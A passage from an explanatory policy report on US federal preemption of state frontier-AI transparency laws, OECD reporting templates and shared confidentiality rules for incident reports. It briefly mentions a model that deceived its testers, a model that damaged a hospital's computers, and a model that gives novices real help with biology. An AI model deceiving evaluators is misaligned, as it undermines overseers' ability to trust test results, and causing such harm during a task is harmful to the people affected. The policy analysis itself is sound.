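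A federal minimum would be harder to apply to disclosure than to pollution limits. If a state required developers to publish more about the biological test, outside experts could check it more thoroughly, but an attacker might also learn more. Congress would need to specify whether "more protective" means publishing more or better protecting dangerous details, and who decides.

### The debate over a patchwork

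Supporters of preemption worry that each state will write its own rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent this. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws.

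The International Center for Law & Economics adds that one state's restrictive law can become a national standard in practice and burden interstate commerce. This objection is almost the opposite of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If all developers follow California's rules nationwide, they have only one set of rules, but voters in other states had no say in them.

State officials can reply that they have already created a common standard. Governor Hochul called New York's law part of a "unified benchmark" with California's, and the two laws share enough text to support that description. The main remaining differences are incident deadlines, the Illinois audit and California's exception for federal contracts.

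The patchwork argument is therefore a weak description of today's publication duties but a stronger prediction. New York's office can add requirements by regulation, and California is considering mandatory verification and wider incident reporting. If a dozen states each added a slightly different audit, developers could spend a lot of money proving the same thing repeatedly.

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi, Singer and others, treats California's law as an experiment that can produce evidence for federal policy. It argues that acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. On this view, state laws are useful because they make developers disclose evidence before Congress settles on a permanent approach. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they have experience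 on both sides of the reporting system but may also have an interest in its future.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey argues for disclosure over prescriptive rules. His argument supports transparency laws at either the state or federal level. It also suggests caution about a permanent federal bar on state laws, since a disclosure rule written in 2026 may require the wrong information in 2029.

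The Institute for Law & AI gives a different reason for federal legislation in its commentary on the June draft. It argues that a frontier AI problem caught the government by surprise, and that the government improvised a response without due process for the affected company. State reports can't easily solve that problem. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address it by setting procedures for emergency orders against dangerous models. The Commerce Department would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not the provisional orders that come first.

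Federal preemption would not remove the European or Chinese duties, but it could affect what Europeans can read. If Congress weakened California's publication duty, Europeans would depend more on the published summaries promised under the Code.

### Common templates and common confidentiality rules

Governments could save developers time, without changing their laws, by asking the same questions. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework for companies that follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The framework's questionnaire covers subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. About twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published answers that spring.

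That framework is useful for comparing companies' general practices. It does not require a developer to publish a particular model's score on the biological test or to disclose that the model deceived its testers, so it could not replace a California transparency report or a European Model Report.

The OECD also published a common framework for AI incident reports in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, but only seven are mandatory. Governments could use these as a shared first page and add their own questions. The developer whose model damaged a Dutch hospital's computers could then enter the date and a description of the harm once, and send the AI Office a longer account of the cause.

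Even with a shared form, governments would have different rules on who may read the reports. California might have to withhold a report that another government could publish, and the AI Office would still need an arrangement under Article 78(5) before sending its copy abroad. Common definitions would matter more than a common form, because the laws differ on which events a developer must report.

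Shared confidentiality rules would do more to reduce duplicate reports, because one authority could pass a report to another. The rules would need to specify who can see trade secrets, whether the recipient's public-records law applies, and what happens if an official finds a danger that the public should know about. Without a rule for that last case, the strictest government's secrecy rules could prevent the others from issuing a warning.

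An agreement could let each authority publish the main conclusion of a serious finding while keeping the details confidential. For example, if the AI Office received the biological test first, it could share the marking scheme with an American regulator under restrictions, and both could warn the public that the model gives novices real help. The developer would still publish its own summary wherever the law required one.
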